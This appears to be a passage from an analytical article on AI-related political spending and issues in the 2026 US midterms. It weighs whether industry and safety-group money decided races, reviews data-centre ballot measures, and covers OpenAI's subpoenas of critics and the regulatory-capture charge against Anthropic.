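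Just before the vote, Rouhandeh put spending at $29 million by groups that promote AI and $21 million by sceptics. The second figure must omit much of the spending on the New York primary, because it includes only $11 million in support for candidates and Public First spent more than that on Bores alone. None of these totals is complete, because Leading the Future also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and federal election records omit some of the money that non-profits spend on political messages.

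In White's count, the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. White includes Public First's candidates on that side, so the count shows that candidates backed by technology money did badly, but it gives little evidence of how the safety groups did against the industry.

### Did AI decide any races?

Donors on both sides had reason to believe they could change election results. Public First called the election "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", and Carson said, "We showed our might."

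If spending by AI safety groups had been decisive, it should have helped Republicans as well as Democrats. Public First's record is what one would expect if its money had made no difference, because Democrats were winning almost everywhere. They flipped more than 40 House seats and at least seven Senate seats. One of those Senate seats was in Kansas, where the party had last won a Senate race in 1932, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). The same swing could explain the populist committees' record against Republicans. It is a weaker explanation for the defeat of Jimmy Gomez, the California Democrat whom Guardrails Alliance opposed, but a single race is weak evidence.

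The swing also explains some of Leading the Future's failures. Estimates of the industry's spending on Graham range from $3.2 million to $4.8 million, and she might have lost however much it spent. Husted also lost in Ohio, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to help him.

A high success rate can mean even less than a low one, because donating to a certain winner doesn't change who sits in the next Congress, though it may buy goodwill there. Fairshake advertised 86 wins in 93 races, but White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites and only 10 of 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future likewise put most of its general-election money, about $10 million, into safe seats.

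Primaries are a fairer test of whether spending affects results, since all the candidates usually belong to one party. Public First spent $960,000 supporting Marques in Alabama and $263,000 supporting Ricketts in Nebraska, and both won their nominations. Bores lost despite far more spending in his support. Gober, whom American Mission supported, won in Texas. These results are too few and too mixed to show that spending had an effect, and some of the winners would surely have won anyway.

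AI may have mattered more as an issue than as a source of money. The 56% of voters who called AI at least a major factor seem to support this, but Hiscott and Hendrycks point out that larger shares said the same of corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Knox (2026) reports in *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge on almost all issues* that voters in NBC's exit poll cared most about the economy and preferred Democrats on almost every subject. A candidate who opposed data centres would therefore have had several other advantages.

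Campaigns evidently thought the subject moved votes. Hashim and colleagues reported that the Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in its messaging for almost half of the key races. The committee posts this messaging publicly so that super PACs can copy it legally. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Campaign staff have better private polling than most outsiders and little reason to waste money, though they can misjudge voters.

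Carson argues that an issue can influence elections without being a majority's first concern, because politics is about "stitching together intense voters". Gun control and abortion have influenced elections this way. The argument is sound in principle, but nobody has yet identified a 2026 race in which voters who cared most about AI made up the winning margin. Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI had not decided people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures.

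Newton (2026), in *The AI backlash needs a plan*, gives AI a larger role in the results. He cites Gina Hinojosa, who unseated Governor Greg Abbott in Texas after promising an immediate moratorium on new data centres, and Sherrod Brown, who called Husted "the face of data centers" and beat him in Ohio. These results show that a Democrat can win while attacking data centres, even in a conservative state, but they don't show how much the attacks helped, because other factors also hurt Republicans that day.

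Voters in ten states opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, nearly 20 of them in Ohio. The only exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Because these votes did not involve a candidate's party or personality, they are the clearest evidence that voters will act on some part of the AI debate. They probably overstate national opposition, since such measures reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. They are also weak evidence of concern about catastrophic risk, since many of these voters may have been worried about electricity bills or water.

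### Subpoenas and the charge of regulatory capture

Safety groups had come under pressure before 2026. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, by NBC News' count. The subpoenas were part of its defence against Elon Musk's lawsuit to stop the company's conversion to a more conventional business.

That October, Calvin said a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena from OpenAI to his home in August. The company wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees, as well as documents about SB 53, which Encode was sponsoring at the time. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, the watchdog that later accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, said the company had asked for a record of everyone he had spoken to about its restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

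Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are routine in litigation. He said it was reasonable to ask who was funding Encode and whether Musk was involved, because the group had filed a brief on Musk's side. Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode and that SB 53 had nothing to do with the lawsuit.

Kwon's explanation justifies asking about Musk's money, but it is much less convincing as a reason to demand a lobbyist's correspondence about a state bill. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and acknowledged that he might be risking his career by saying so. The subpoenas did not silence Encode or the Midas Project, but answering a subpoena takes lawyers and time, which may deter a small group from criticising a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

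In the same month, Sacks responded to an essay by Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, about Clark's fear of increasingly capable AI. Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. Regulatory capture means that companies bend regulation to serve themselves, for example by supporting rules that only established firms can afford to follow.

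Amodei responded to the charge about start-ups by saying that Anthropic had supported SB 53 partly because it exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue from its main duties. He added that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company had no reason to harm them.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in the rules. It already pays for safety tests and safeguards, so a law that made competitors do the same would reduce their cost advantage. Its reputation as the careful developer can also help it sell to businesses and governments. Most of its 2026 models fell below the state laws' computation threshold, which also benefits the company, though nothing suggests that Anthropic chose the threshold for that reason.

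Anthropic's interest in the rules is a good reason for legislators to look for evidence from people the company does not pay, but it doesn't show that the rules are bad, because a company can benefit from a rule that also protects the public. Legislators could apply the same caution to Sacks, since Irwin and colleagues reported that executives at his venture capital firm are directors of Innovation Council Action, a political group working on AI.
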